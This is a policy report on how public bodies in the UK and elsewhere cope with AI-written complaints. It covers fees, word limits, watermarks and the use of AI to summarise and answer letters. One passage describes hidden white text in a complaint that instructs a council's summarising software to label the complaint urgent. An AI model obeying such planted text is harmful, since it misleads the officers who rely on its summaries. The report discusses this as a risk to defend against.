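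A client who gets negligent advice from a solicitor can sue, and the solicitor must carry insurance, but someone who gets such advice from a general chatbot has no comparable protection. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* found that 58% of the existing standards relevant to such tools are unenforceable guidance. Protection was weakest in identifying vulnerable people, directing users to specialist help, and giving them a way to complain. Conversations with a chatbot also lack the legal protection of conversations with a solicitor, so an opponent could in theory use them as evidence, according to the University of Sussex article.

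AI can come with more protection than this. Garfield AI is a regulated law firm whose service is an AI assistant that helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, its first court victory was for a freelance consultant, who won the full £7,000 a client owed her after a three-hour hearing. However, debt claims are narrow and fairly standard, and a firm that has to answer for its mistakes may be unwilling to offer the same service for a messy dispute about social care.

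### Do AI-written complaints succeed more often?

Nobody knows whether a chatbot works as a free lawyer, because public bodies and courts record who won but seldom who used AI. News stories cannot answer the question either, because a tenant who uses a chatbot and wins against a landlord makes a better story than one who loses.

*Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the case of David, a tenant in south London whose landlord wanted another £17.92 a month. David looked up similar flats on the property website Zoopla, then used AI to draft the paperwork, check his work and compile the evidence. The tribunal rejected the increase and cut his existing rent by about $279 (roughly £210) a month.

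The result was impressive, but David found the comparable rents himself, and they may have mattered more than the drafting. Most tenants whose cases were decided in September also did better than their landlord had proposed. To credit AI with any of this, we would need to know how often tenants win with and without it.

The closest evidence on outcomes comes from German social courts. Some of them attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims, according to Schmitz and colleagues, who report no evidence that claimants' chances have improved. This doesn't show that their chances have stayed the same, and courts may not yet have decided many of the new cases. If the success rate is unchanged, about 55% more people will have won. AI would then have helped many claimants by getting them to court, even though it made no individual case stronger.

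Even a public body that recorded AI use could easily misread the results. In the invented example below, AI raises the chance of success by five percentage points for both strong and weak complaints, but people with weak complaints are more likely to use it.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong complaints | 800, of which 560 succeed (70%) | 300, of which 225 succeed (75%) |
| Weak complaints | 200, of which 40 succeed (20%) | 700, of which 175 succeed (25%) |
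| All complaints | 1,000, of which 600 succeed (60%) | 1,000, of which 400 succeed (40%) |

The council in this example would see that AI users succeed much less often and might conclude that chatbots harm them, when in fact chatbots help. If well-organised people with good evidence were the keenest users, the council could instead overestimate how much chatbots help. The parking penalty experiment described earlier would avoid both errors if the council also counted how many drivers in each group got their penalty cancelled.

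Chatbots may have only a small effect on ordinary complaints. Ombudsmen ask people to describe in plain words what happened and how it affected them, so legal language adds little. A chatbot probably helps more when it tells someone about a deadline or asks for a photograph that proves their point.

### Who gains most?

People who struggle to write have the most to gain from a chatbot. It can turn dictated notes into a letter for someone who cannot type for long, and translate both the complaint and the council's reply for someone who reads little English. Carolyn Ellis-Gage, the head of the special school in Norwich, saw this benefit among parents with low literacy. For a simple complaint about a missed repair, a chatbot may be all the help that people who struggle to write need.

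But the same people are often the least able to check what the chatbot has written. A man who reads little English cannot easily tell that it has added a threat of legal action to his complaint, let alone that a judgment it cites is Canadian. The risk is small when he reports a broken lift and much larger when he brings a court case. So vulnerable people probably gain most from chatbots in the informal stages of a dispute, while confident people probably gain most in the formal ones.

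The known winners fit this pattern fairly well. Hopkins, a part-time software engineer and experienced AI user, knew to check its references. David was paying about $3,400 a month for a one-bedroom flat and knew how to find comparable rents. Foster and Hitchens had less money, but they could research a point of law for months and argue it in the High Court. Reporters are also more likely to notice people like these, so there may be many unreported successes.

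Surveys provide little evidence about the people with the greatest need. The Legal Services Board found that 70% of respondents expected AI to make legal services easier to use, 66% expected better accessibility and 64% expected lower costs. These expectations may not be met in a real dispute. The board's news story describes the sample as 1,000 adults representative of England and Wales, but its research page (Legal Services Board, 2026) describes them as members of its Public Panel, which consists of people who have used legal services (*LSB Public Panel AI Powered Legal Services*, 2026). The panel would therefore tend to miss anyone who has never managed to get legal help.

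Money may also come to matter more. If specialist tools prove much more reliable than free chatbots, people who can afford £124 a month will get better advice. The High Court's ruling helps litigants only after they win, so poorer ones still have to find the money first, as Foster and Hitchens did by borrowing from a relative.

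## Can public bodies make complaining harder, and should they?

Public bodies can lawfully make complaining harder in several ways. Most of these barriers reduce the number of letters but do little to shorten them, and they tend to deter people who already find complaining difficult.

Governments have added friction sparingly so far. In the 84 cases of suspected agentic flooding that Schmitz and colleagues collected, the government explicitly responded in 56%, often only with advice on using AI. It introduced AI tools in 25% of cases, added friction in 17% and made small changes to the service's design in 15%. Some cases fall into more than one category. In Japan, for example, the authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments on an energy plan.

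Schmitz and colleagues write that these responses appear effective, but they did not measure the effects. One of their examples, Australia's reintroduction of fees for freedom of information (FOI) requests, never happened. They think friction could still become the default response, because introducing a fee or a cap is much quicker than redesigning a service.

### Word limits and fixed forms

A word limit makes complaints shorter but does not stop anyone from sending them. It may slightly increase the number of complaints, since a person with four grievances can send four short ones instead of one long one.

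In the UK, courts and tribunals use length limits the most. Money Claim Online, a court website for recovering debts, allows 1,080 characters for the details of a claim, or roughly 180 words. The Court of Appeal normally limits each side's outline argument to 25 pages. Both rules are older than ChatGPT, but the employment tribunals' guidance on page limits for interim relief is partly a response to AI.

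Claimants who need more space than the limit on money claims allows can send the details in a separate document. That may be one reason Schmitz and colleagues still classed online money claims as a service where requests had become more complex. A limit that does not cover attachments will probably achieve little.

Other public bodies have less freedom to set strict limits. In England, people can complain to the NHS or about adult social care in writing, electronically or orally. Under the Housing Ombudsman's code, tenants must be able to complain in any way and to any member of staff. An FOI request that meets the Act's basic requirements is valid without a form. So these bodies can offer a form and encourage people to use it, but they can't ignore a complaint because it arrived as a nine-page email. Barnet Council and Mid Cheshire Hospitals say only that they may ask for a simpler version.

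A good form would still help by asking what happened, when it happened and what the person wants. The missed repair appointments would then appear near the start with their dates, instead of on page five without them. The form may also be easier to complete than a letter, and if it is, more people will complain.

Chatbots make word limits less of a burden, since they can cut nine pages to 300 words in seconds. The limits are harder on people who write without help, because they have to decide for themselves what to leave out.

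#### The duty to adjust for disabled people

Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies in Great Britain must make reasonable adjustments when their way of working puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. They have to plan for this before somebody objects. A person with a brain injury may be unable to condense a long dispute into 300 words, so a council with that word limit might take the complaint by phone or accept a longer letter.

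The duty applies to all the barriers discussed here. It allows word limits, forms and identity checks, but staff must be able to make exceptions. Considering each exception uses some of the staff time the barrier was supposed to save.

Using a chatbot could be a reasonable adjustment. Loosemore (2026) raises this possibility in *The end to governing in prose* for disabled people who might use AI-generated phone and video calls to deal with the state. He thinks a ban on such calls would be tricky to write. The argument is at least as strong for a person with dyslexia who uses a chatbot to write a letter.

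### The employment tribunal fees of 2013 to 2017

A fee reduces the number of complaints but not their length. It could make them longer, because someone who has paid for one complaint has a reason to put everything into it.

From July 2013, a worker had to pay £390 to take a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, to a full hearing. Unfair dismissal and discrimination claims cost £1,200. People with low incomes and little savings could apply for a reduction. Claims fell by about two-thirds and did not recover while the fees lasted.

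The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and in July 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that they had been unlawful from the start. The judges concluded that some households on low to middle incomes could pay only by giving up ordinary, reasonable spending. Other workers could afford the fee but had no sensible reason to pay it. Few people would spend £390 to recover £200 in wages unless they were almost certain to win and get the fee back.

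The minister had set the fees under a general power from Parliament. The court held that this power did not extend to preventing people from getting justice. It also found that the higher fee indirectly discriminated against women, who brought a disproportionate share of the claims it applied to.

The government had hoped the fees would deter weak claims, but the court noted that the success rate was lower after they came in. The rate should have risen if the fees had mainly removed weak claims, so they were evidently a poor way to select the claims most worth hearing.

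The fees would probably shorten the queue, though. Tribunals received 50,000 single claims in the year to March 2026 and closed 26,000. If fees again cut claims by two-thirds, tribunals would receive about 17,000 a year, and if they kept closing 26,000, the backlog would shrink by 9,000 a year. The backlog of 64,000 would still take about seven years to clear, and many people with good claims would not make them.

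The UNISON ruling did not outlaw all tribunal fees, and in January 2024 the government consulted on a £55 fee, which it never introduced. The ruling concerned access to courts and tribunals, so it does not directly prevent a fee for complaining to a council. But a public body generally needs authority from Parliament to charge for its work, so a council could not simply decide to charge £20 for reading a complaint.

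Fees are easier to defend when they fall on businesses that profit from complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service now charges professional representatives for bringing cases, while consumers who complain for themselves pay nothing. The Netherlands took a similar approach to objections to property tax valuations, according to Schmitz and colleagues, by stopping intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of request.

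### Australia's plan to charge for information requests

Australia's government introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have brought back an application fee for FOI requests, abolished at federal level in 2010. The fee would have been around A$50 (about £25), with an exemption for people who wanted their own personal information, according to *No bots about it, government can't even identify if an FoI request* (Johnson, 2025). Such requests made up 72% of the total in 2023–24, so the fee would have applied to the other 28%, which include requests from journalists, researchers and opposition politicians.

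AI was part of the justification. The health minister, Mark Butler, said the government was "being inundated by anonymous requests" and was sure that AI or bots had generated many of them. He said some might be linked to foreign powers. In October 2025, senators asked the Attorney-General's Department for examples, and Johnson reports that officials could not identify any request from a bot.

The department had better evidence of people using chatbots. In *Chapter 2* of an Australian Senate committee's report on the bill, Celeste Moran, a senior official at the department, said some agencies were receiving requests written with the help of AI that were often voluminous and hard to understand. Staff sometimes had to go back to the requester several times to find out what they wanted. British FOI officers describe the same problem, but a flat fee is a poor remedy because the person pays A$50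 whether the request is two lines or six pages long.

Requests to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, rose by 2,288% in 2023–24. This is the strongest example of a surge, but it may have had nothing to do with AI. The regulator said many of the requests belonged to a campaign to divert its resources, and that people had sent most of them through a single website. A fee would probably have stopped much of that campaign.

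The bill would also have banned anonymous requests and let officials refuse any request that needed more than 40 hours of work. The UK already requires people to give their name, and its cost limit is lower, equivalent to 18 or 24 hours of work. British FOI officers still report long, confusing requests, so Australia had little reason to expect these measures to stop such requests.

The bill passed the lower house in November 2025, as the Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) page shows, but lacked support in the Senate. The government withdrew it on 5 March 2026. The finance minister, Katy Gallagher, told senators the government remained committed to the reform, according to OpenAustralia (2026).

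Critics said the government was using AI as an excuse. Gabrielle Appleby, a law professor and research director of the Centre for Public Integrity, said in LSJ's *Government backs down on FOI law reforms* that the government had presented no evidence for its claims about AI and Russian bots. She pointed to a 2023 inquiry that had called the system "dysfunctional and broken", largely because of under-resourcing and weak accountability. Clancy Moore of Transparency International Australia blamed delay, underfunding and the overuse of secrecy claims. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) argues more broadly that AI gives governments a new excuse for secretive and poor decisions.

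The criticism of the bot claims is convincing, because the government's own officials could not support those claims. But Moran's testimony suggests that AI-written requests do cause trouble, and Appleby herself said agencies need practical tools for dealing with unreasonable or abusive requests.

The UK government has not proposed an FOI fee in response to AI, but the same test would apply to any future proposal. Ministers would need to show how much of the work comes from AI-written requests and why a fee would reduce that work.

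### Limits per person and identity checks

A limit per person works best when a few people account for much of the workload. Two people sent 11% of the appeals the Scottish Information Commissioner received in 2025–26, so his new power to limit how many of one person's appeals his staff investigate at a time could help substantially. Such a limit would not help an MP's office where 500 constituents each send one long email.

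Courts can impose stricter limits. A judge in England and Wales can make a civil restraint order against someone who repeatedly brings claims or applications that are totally without merit, and that person then needs a judge's permission to bring more. Someone who uses a chatbot to bring one weak claim is not at risk of such an order.

For other public bodies, the rules depend on the procedure. An authority can refuse an FOI request on the existing grounds of cost, repetition or vexatiousness, but it cannot limit each resident to three requests a year. A council has more freedom to limit complaints under procedures it designed itself, as long as it applies the limit fairly and allows for urgent cases.

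A limit is also easy to avoid if the office does not know who is writing. One person can open ten email accounts and have a chatbot write in a different style for each. Identity checks would make this harder, which is why Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed services. But these checks would not shorten letters from people who give their real names.

In the UK, an organisation can ask for proof of identity before releasing personal data if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. Routine identity checks on FOI requests would be much harder to justify. The Freedom of Information Act requires a name, but the answer should generally be the same whoever asks. Checks could also deter whistleblowers, since the authority that receives the request may be their employer, and make requests harder for people who have no passport or driving licence.

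Bot checks are a weaker alternative. Australia's information commissioner suggests that agencies could offer an online request form with a bot check, while still accepting requests by other routes. But Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles on many websites, no longer reliably distinguish people from software. Moran also told the Senate committee that Washington state lets agencies refuse requests they believe a bot generated. A similar rule in Britain would miss most of the letters that staff complain about, because a person pastes the chatbot's text into an email and sends it.

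### Unreasonable complainants

Most councils, ombudsmen and NHS bodies have a policy on unreasonable or persistent complainants. Under a typical policy, staff first warn the person, and may then accept contact only by email or through one named officer, or stop replying about a matter they have closed. The restriction lasts for a fixed period and is then reviewed.

These policies can reduce both the number and the length of letters, because a manager can limit a person to one email a week, no longer than a page. They suit people who answer every reply with another 20 pages within half an hour, but not someone who has sent a single long letter, however irritating it is.

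Restrictions are lawful if they are proportionate and the body can give reasons for them. Under the Housing Ombudsman's code, landlords must review restrictions regularly and take the Equality Act into account. The Act matters here because behaviour that looks obsessive may result from a disability. A restriction cannot remove a legal right. A council that has stopped answering someone's emails about a parking dispute must still consider a valid FOI request or a new complaint about a leaking roof from that person.

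Chatbots complicate these judgements. Staff could once treat 14 letters in a month as a sign of fixation, because writing them took so much effort. With a chatbot, 14 letters may take an hour, and any threats in them may come from the software. The letters create the same work for staff either way, but a phone call might settle the matter if the complainant did not mean to start a fight.

### Could public bodies ban AI text?

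A public body that wanted to reject AI-written complaints would first have to recognise them reliably. One proposed solution is a watermark, a hidden pattern that the AI company adds to the text. When several words would fit equally well, the software uses a secret key to favour some of them. Readers don't notice, but over hundreds of words the favoured ones appear more often than they would by chance, and a detector with the key can measure this.

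The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a way that machines can read. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply, as Ball writes in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026).

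On 5 October, OpenAI announced that it would watermark ChatGPT's text for eligible users in the EU. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". The company published test results for a detector set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of those of roughly 300 words. The rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words changed.

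An unedited nine-page complaint would be long enough for such a detector. But the watermark is harder to find in text that allows little choice of words, such as mathematics, and the same may be true of a letter full of quotations from statutes. A British council could not run the test, because OpenAI gives the detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. OpenAI also does not watermark ChatGPT's text outside the EU by default. The public in the EU lacks effective detection tools too, which Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, called disappointing (Byrne, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, 2026).

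Anthropic will watermark all text from supported models in all its products, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. But Stan's *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026) reports that the watermark also flags text Claude has only proofread. A detector could therefore give the same result for a tenant who wrote her own complaint and asked Claude to correct the spelling as for one who typed three sentences and sent whatever Claude wrote.

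People can also avoid watermarks altogether. Loosemore points out that open models such as Qwen, which anyone can run on their own computer, either add no watermark or can easily be stopped from adding one. Few ordinary complainants will go to that trouble, but an organised campaign might, and it could send far more letters.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would save public bodies little work. An FOI request is valid whether a person or an AI wrote it, and an AI-written complaint may still describe a real problem, such as a damp bedroom. If a council rejected a tenant's letter, she could rewrite it in her own words, and the officer would have the same repair to investigate. Watermarks would be more useful for research. If AI companies gave public bodies access to their detectors, an office could estimate what share of its letters involve AI without relying on caseworkers' guesses.

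### Who waits, and who gives up?

The best argument for barriers is that without them, long queues also keep people out, though less visibly. When ten long letters delay everyone else by weeks, the people waiting include tenants with no heating and parents whose child has no school place. Waiting is hardest for those with the least money and the most urgent problems. Some workers have already abandoned tribunal claims or settled for less because they could not face waiting until 2029 for a hearing.

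The argument against barriers is that they put off the wrong people. Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that friction disproportionately deters people who are poorer, less comfortable with technology or otherwise vulnerable. Appleby says the same of FOI, where well-resourced organisations can get around obstacles that stop individuals. Loosemore adds that when somebody fails to get through a form, their unmet needs turn up elsewhere in the system, later and at greater cost. For example, a tenant who gives up on a complaint about mould may end up in hospital.

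Both arguments can be right, because barriers differ in whom they deter and how much work they save. In the invented example below, 100 people want to complain each week, half of them on low incomes, and the office has 100 hours to answer them.

| | No barrier | £30 fee | Two-page limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints from people on low incomes | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Complaints from everyone else | 50 | 30 | 50 |
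| Hours per complaint | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total hours | 200 | 80 | 95 |

Without a barrier, the office falls another 100 hours behind every week. Both the fee and the limit let it keep up, but the fee stops 60 people from complaining, 40 of them on low incomes, while the limit stops five. The limit works this well only because length accounts for half the work here. If each short complaint still took an hour and a half, the total would be about 143 hours and the queue would keep growing.

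A waiver for people on low incomes would make the fee fairer, but they would have to apply for it and prove their income. The tribunal fees had such a scheme, and claims still fell by two-thirds. A chatbot can help with the application, but people who narrowly fail to qualify would still have to pay the fee.

Public bodies that need relief quickly should therefore probably start with short forms and page limits, with a phone line for people who can't use them. They should restrict individuals only when a few people take up much of the staff time. Fees for ordinary complainants should come last, if at all. But Loosemore predicts that once AI appeals every decision by default, governments will put a fee or some other hurdle on any appeals that survive, and people who had a case will suffer.

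## Can public bodies answer AI-written complaints with AI

Public bodies can lawfully use AI to summarise complaints, sort them and draft replies, and several already do some of this. The time saved is probably modest if an officer checks the work properly, and there is no good evidence that faster replies lead to fewer letters.

Wiltshire Council was considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies, ifeng reported in November 2026. *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the council was already using AI to help with administration so that officers could concentrate on investigating complaints. The council plans to write guidance on responsible use in 2026–27 and says human judgement will remain central.

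Perry Holmes, Wiltshire Council's director for legal and governance, discussed the council's use of AI in a video interview, *Wiltshire Council on rising complaints and the use of AI* (Eichler, 2026). Neither article names the software or sets out what officers must check. The council's promise of "human judgement" could mean rereading the whole complaint or glancing at a draft, so its guidance to officers will matter more.

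Wiltshire Council received 783 formal complaints in 2025–26, up 27%, and 2,384 service requests, up 40%. AI is unlikely to be the only cause. *Wiltshire Council sees annual complaints surge* (Lepone, 2025) reports that complaints had also risen by 22% the year before, and that about half of that increase came from a spike in complaints about housing services and assets.

If AI saved half an hour on each formal complaint, Wiltshire would gain about 390 hours a year, roughly a quarter of one full-time post. If it also saved half an hour on each service request, the total would be about one full-time post. That would help a small complaints team but would not greatly change the council's finances.

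### Which other public bodies use AI?

Most councils that use AI apply it to general office work. *AI in local government* (2026), a University of Birmingham review of 101 case studies, found that note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses. Some councils also had chatbots that gave information about services or directed people to the right team.

Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, appears in many of the examples. East Sussex County Council has been evaluating it for summaries and drafts but says in *Microsoft Copilot 365 (Copilot)* that Copilot will not make decisions about residents. Social care staff in Rhondda Cynon Taf use it to draft and summarise case notes and remain responsible for the final record, according to Apolitical's *Adopting Microsoft 365 Copilot across three South Wales councils*. Bath and North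 East Somerset Council uses AI for first drafts in some services and requires a qualified officer to review, edit and approve the final version.

Stein (2026) reports in *Hi, how can I help?* that the London borough of Lewisham gave its staff Copilot without a published AI policy or scrutiny by councillors. Lewisham also receives AI-written complaints, some of which refer to "Federal Criminals", a phrase from American law.

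In Dorset, senior officers wanted to accept formal complaints only through an online form. Keep 106 reports that Councillor Andy Todd objected during a debate and suggested that the council instead use AI to support both the complaints team and the person complaining. He did not describe a particular system.

Central government has used AI on larger volumes of text. The Department for Work and Pensions uses it to scan incoming post, reportedly around 25,000 letters and emails a day, for claimants who may be vulnerable and need help sooner. The software changes the order in which staff read the letters. When a letter mentions suicide, having staff read it sooner may be more valuable than a quicker reply. But a person whose letter the software wrongly ranks as routine will wait longer and probably never know why.

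The government's AI team built Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Councils have similar commercial tools, and Schmitz and colleagues found AI being used to analyse the sentiment of comments on local plans. Governments had introduced AI tools in a quarter of the cases they studied, and nearly all of those tools handled a single step of the work.

There are fewer examples from MPs' offices and ombudsmen. In 2025 the Labour MP Mark Sewards launched an AI version of himself that constituents could talk to online. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's chatbot explains how to complain. Both answer questions before a case begins, but staff in these offices are struggling with the correspondence that follows.

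### One complaint, with AI at each step

Suppose a council has software for every step of handling the nine-page complaint about mould described earlier. The times below are invented, but they show where AI could help.

| Step | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Log and acknowledge the complaint | 10 | 3 |
| Read and summarise it | 30 | 10 |
| Separate the demands | 15 | 5 |
| Find records and ring the repair team | 40 | 40 |
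| Draft a reply | 60 | 15 |
| Check the draft | 10 | 35 |
| Decide the complaint | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 180 | 123 |

AI saves 57 minutes here, just under a third of the total time. Calling the repair team takes as long as before, and inspecting the bedroom would too.

At intake, the software logs the email and sends an acknowledgement. It might mistake a follow-up for a new complaint, which would leave two officers investigating the same mould. An officer also still has to write the complaint definition when the acknowledgement is automatic.

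The software then summarises the nine pages in half a page. An officer who reads only the summary won't know if it leaves out a line on page seven about the daughter's asthma, so the table allows ten minutes for the officer to skim the original as well. A summary can also repeat the invented Court of Appeal judgment as if it were real. Somebody could even use hidden text in the letter, such as white text, to instruct the software to describe the complaint as urgent.

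Sorting comes next. If the software misses the tenant's request for her records on page six, the deadline may pass before anyone starts looking. Recognising such a request is fairly easy, but deciding whether an angry email about a leak is a request for a repair or a formal complaint takes judgement. An article on the website of Manchester Digital, a trade body for technology companies, therefore seems to oversimplify when it includes sorting among the "judgement-free" tasks suited to AI.

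Drafting saves the most time, 45 minutes, but if the software drafts a reply before the officer has decided the complaint, it has to assume an outcome. If the draft apologises for the missed appointments and rejects everything else, a tired officer may accept that outcome without considering the alternatives. It would be safer for the officer to decide first, type the decision and reasons in a few lines, and let the software turn them into a letter. Even then, the draft could promise a repair date that the repair team cannot meet.

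The officer then has to check a letter they didn't write, which takes longer than rereading their own. ModernGov's *How public sector organisations should respond to AI generated complaints* suggests asking whether a reply sounds natural, acknowledges emotion, feels personal and would reassure the reader. These are useful questions, but a warm, personal letter can still get the date of a missed appointment wrong, so the officer also needs to compare every fact with the file.

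West Midlands Police showed what can happen when nobody checks AI output. In 2025 the force advised on whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should be allowed to attend a match in Birmingham. Its evidence included a previous match against West Ham that never took place. In January 2026 the chief constable said the error had come from Copilot. This was a police intelligence report, not a reply to a complaint, but several people could have caught the mistake before it reached the officials making the decision.

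If the council officer spends ten minutes on the check instead of 35, the time saved rises from 57 minutes to 82. A manager with a backlog therefore has a reason to rush the check, even though it is the only step that makes the others safe.

### What have UK trials measured?

The best UK figures on volume come from Consult, software the government used in 2025 to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking it.

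But 22 hours for 50,000 responses is about 1.6 seconds each, so the experts cannot have read them all. That may be acceptable for identifying the main themes in a national consultation, but it would be a poor way to answer complaints, because each person is waiting for a decision about their own case.

Planning officers in West Oxfordshire and Cotswold have tested a similar tool, which tags comments by keyword and summarises the longer ones. It cut the time they spent on repetitive administrative tasks by an estimated 85%, according to the Local Government Association's *West Oxfordshire and Cotswold District Councils*. If those tasks took up 40% of an officer's time on a consultation, the tool would cut the total by 34%. The 85% estimate comes from a pilot that the councils regarded as a success.

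Trials of general office assistants have had mixed results. In late 2024 the government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. They estimated the savings themselves, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would otherwise have taken.

The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial of Copilot in the same months and observed some staff doing set tasks. Staff with Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than those without it, but they saved extremely little time on emails. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings made staff more productive overall. This trial is a better guide to complaint handling than the 26-minute figure because much of that work is summarising and writing emails, but only a few people took part in the observed tasks.

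Both trials used 2024 software. The models available in late 2026 are far more capable and would probably write better summaries with fewer mistakes. Checking the summaries might still take an officer almost as long, because the officer can't tell in advance which ones contain mistakes.

Contact centres report larger gains. Digitalisation World's *Buckinghamshire Council embraces Copilot for Microsoft 365 to improve services* says calls to the council became 30 seconds to two minutes shorter. The centre handles about 8,500 calls a week, so this would save 70 to 280 hours a week if it applied to every call. The article reads like an advertisement and does not explain how the council measured the change.

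Westminster City Council's chatbot had answered 33,400 queries since September 2025 and resolved 89.5% of them without staff, according to Datta in *Westminster City Council resolves almost 90 per cent of queries*. Staff had to deal with the remaining 3,500 or so. But a query about bin collection days is much easier to answer than a complaint, and some of the "resolved" queries may have come from residents who gave up.

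#### The Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews

The most worrying UK figure on accuracy comes from a Home Office test of a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. In one internal check, 45 of 203 summaries (22%) reportedly failed, according to documents obtained by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group. With a sample of this size, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 28%.

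The Home Office's own evaluation, published in April 2025, reported a lower figure, with 9% of summaries in a pilot inaccurate or lacking references to the transcript. It said that staff had removed these summaries before they reached decision-makers. The two figures may be based on different batches or different standards. A missing page reference and an invented threat of torture could both count as failures, but only the invented threat might change a decision on its own.

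The tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, according to the same evaluation. Yet fewer than half of the officials who looked at the summaries said these gave them the correct information. The saving will shrink if officials have to go back to the transcript whenever they doubt a summary.

The 22% comes from asylum interviews, so it should not be applied to complaints sent to councils. An asylum interview is a long series of questions and answers, often through an interpreter, and small inconsistencies can decide the claim. Somebody who complains about a missed bin collection has usually stated the problem directly and can correct the council if it misunderstands. But a complaint may contain invented law or irrelevant demands, which an interview transcript generally does not. The Home Office check is still a good model for councils. They could compare 200 summaries with the original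 complaints before relying on the software, and publish the result.

### Does a person have to decide?

Data protection law does not require a person to make every decision. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has given UK organisations more freedom to automate decisions about people. The rules apply when a "significant decision", one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, is made without meaningful human involvement.

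An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. If the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health information, the organisation generally also needs either the person's explicit consent or a basis in law together with a substantial public interest.

A reply that apologises for a missed bin collection is unlikely to be a significant decision, but a refusal to fund somebody's home care almost certainly is, and it would depend on health data. If an officer approves 60 AI-drafted refusals in an hour, or one a minute, the council would struggle to show that the human involvement was meaningful.

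Other laws limit what councils can leave to software. In England and Wales, the Local Government Act 1972 allows a council to delegate its functions to a committee, an officer or another council. It does not mention computer programs, so a council that let software refuse applications by itself would probably need some other legal authority. An officer can use software to help but must still make the decision.

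The duty to consider complaints properly may not require somebody to read every page. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal accepted that a minister could base a decision on a summary by officials. But the minister is taken to know only what the summary contains. If it omits something the law required the minister to consider, the decision may be unlawful.

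The same reasoning would presumably apply to an AI summary. If the summary left out a fact on page seven of the complaint and the officer never looked at that page, the council could not defend itself by pointing out that the fact was there. Similarly, public bodies must conscientiously take consultation responses into account. Sorting responses into themes by machine seems compatible with this rule as long as somebody checks that the themes are accurate and looks at unusual responses.

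Complaints that are carelessly dismissed are likely to come back. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman investigated 23 complaints about Wiltshire Council in 2025–26 and upheld 19, according to its *Wiltshire Council* page. The council's uphold rate was close to the average for similar authorities. These complaints were a small, selected group, but they show that some people who remain dissatisfied after a council's final answer are right.

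#### Can people ask to see the prompts?

The ICO says people can use the Freedom of Information Act to request the prompts staff type into an AI tool and the text it produces, because both are recorded information held by the authority, like an email or a handwritten note. In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave *New Scientist* some of the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary.

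The usual exemptions and cost limits apply, and an authority has to provide only what it still holds. If its software deletes conversations after 30 days under a normal retention policy, there may be nothing left to release. Deleting them after a request arrives in order to prevent disclosure is a criminal offence.

An AI summary of the complaint from the tenant with mould would mostly be her personal data, so she could get it through a subject access request. She might find that the software had left out her daughter's asthma, or that an officer had asked it to "find reasons to reject this". Disclosure could make officers more careful, but it also gives persistent complainants something new to ask for, and a chatbot could easily suggest it.

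### AI letters and AI replies

Supporters of AI argue that machines write faster than people can read, so an office that reads every page by hand will always be at a disadvantage if a resident can produce 20 pages for a few pence. Schmitz and colleagues think wider use of AI agents could greatly increase the number of cases a government service can process, although they accept that there is no precedent for this. ifeng reports that people in the field said public bodies may have to screen AI-written letters with AI, while leaving facts and final decisions to humans.

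This argument is strongest for the longest letters. In the mould example, reading took 30 of the 180 minutes, so even a perfect summary could save at most 30 minutes. For the 200-page complaint that council lawyers described, reading would be most of the work. But a summary of 200 pages leaves more out, and an officer will be less inclined to go back to the original.

Critics fear that the two sides will exchange letters nobody has written or read. A resident's chatbot might send a ten-page complaint about mould, the council's software might reply to all 14 numbered points, and the chatbot might then dispute nine of the answers. Each round could take a few minutes without anyone treating the mould. Schmitz and colleagues cite civil society groups' concerns that AI makes it harder to tell who is accountable for a decision, as well as concerns about bias and a lack of transparency.

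Complainants may also resent a reply written by AI, even if they used a chatbot themselves. In Ireland, politicians objected when they found that council staff were using AI to answer them. One said of the replies, "We cannot send them out to constituents", according to The Echo's *Concerns council staff using AI to respond to politicians*. A British MP's caseworker would have the same difficulty forwarding such a reply, because the constituent had asked for help and would be getting another generated letter.

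A council can usually stop responding to a formal complaint after the second stage. Endless correspondence is a greater risk in emails to MPs, which have no final stage, and in informal exchanges about planning or parking. Even a two-stage procedure may only move the dispute to the ombudsman, whose staff are already overloaded.

#### Do faster replies lead to more letters?

Nobody seems to have measured whether faster replies from a UK public body reduce or increase the number of further letters. People often write again because they have heard nothing, so a quick answer should prevent some reminders. But complainants can also use a chatbot to rebut the reply, which could lead to more letters.

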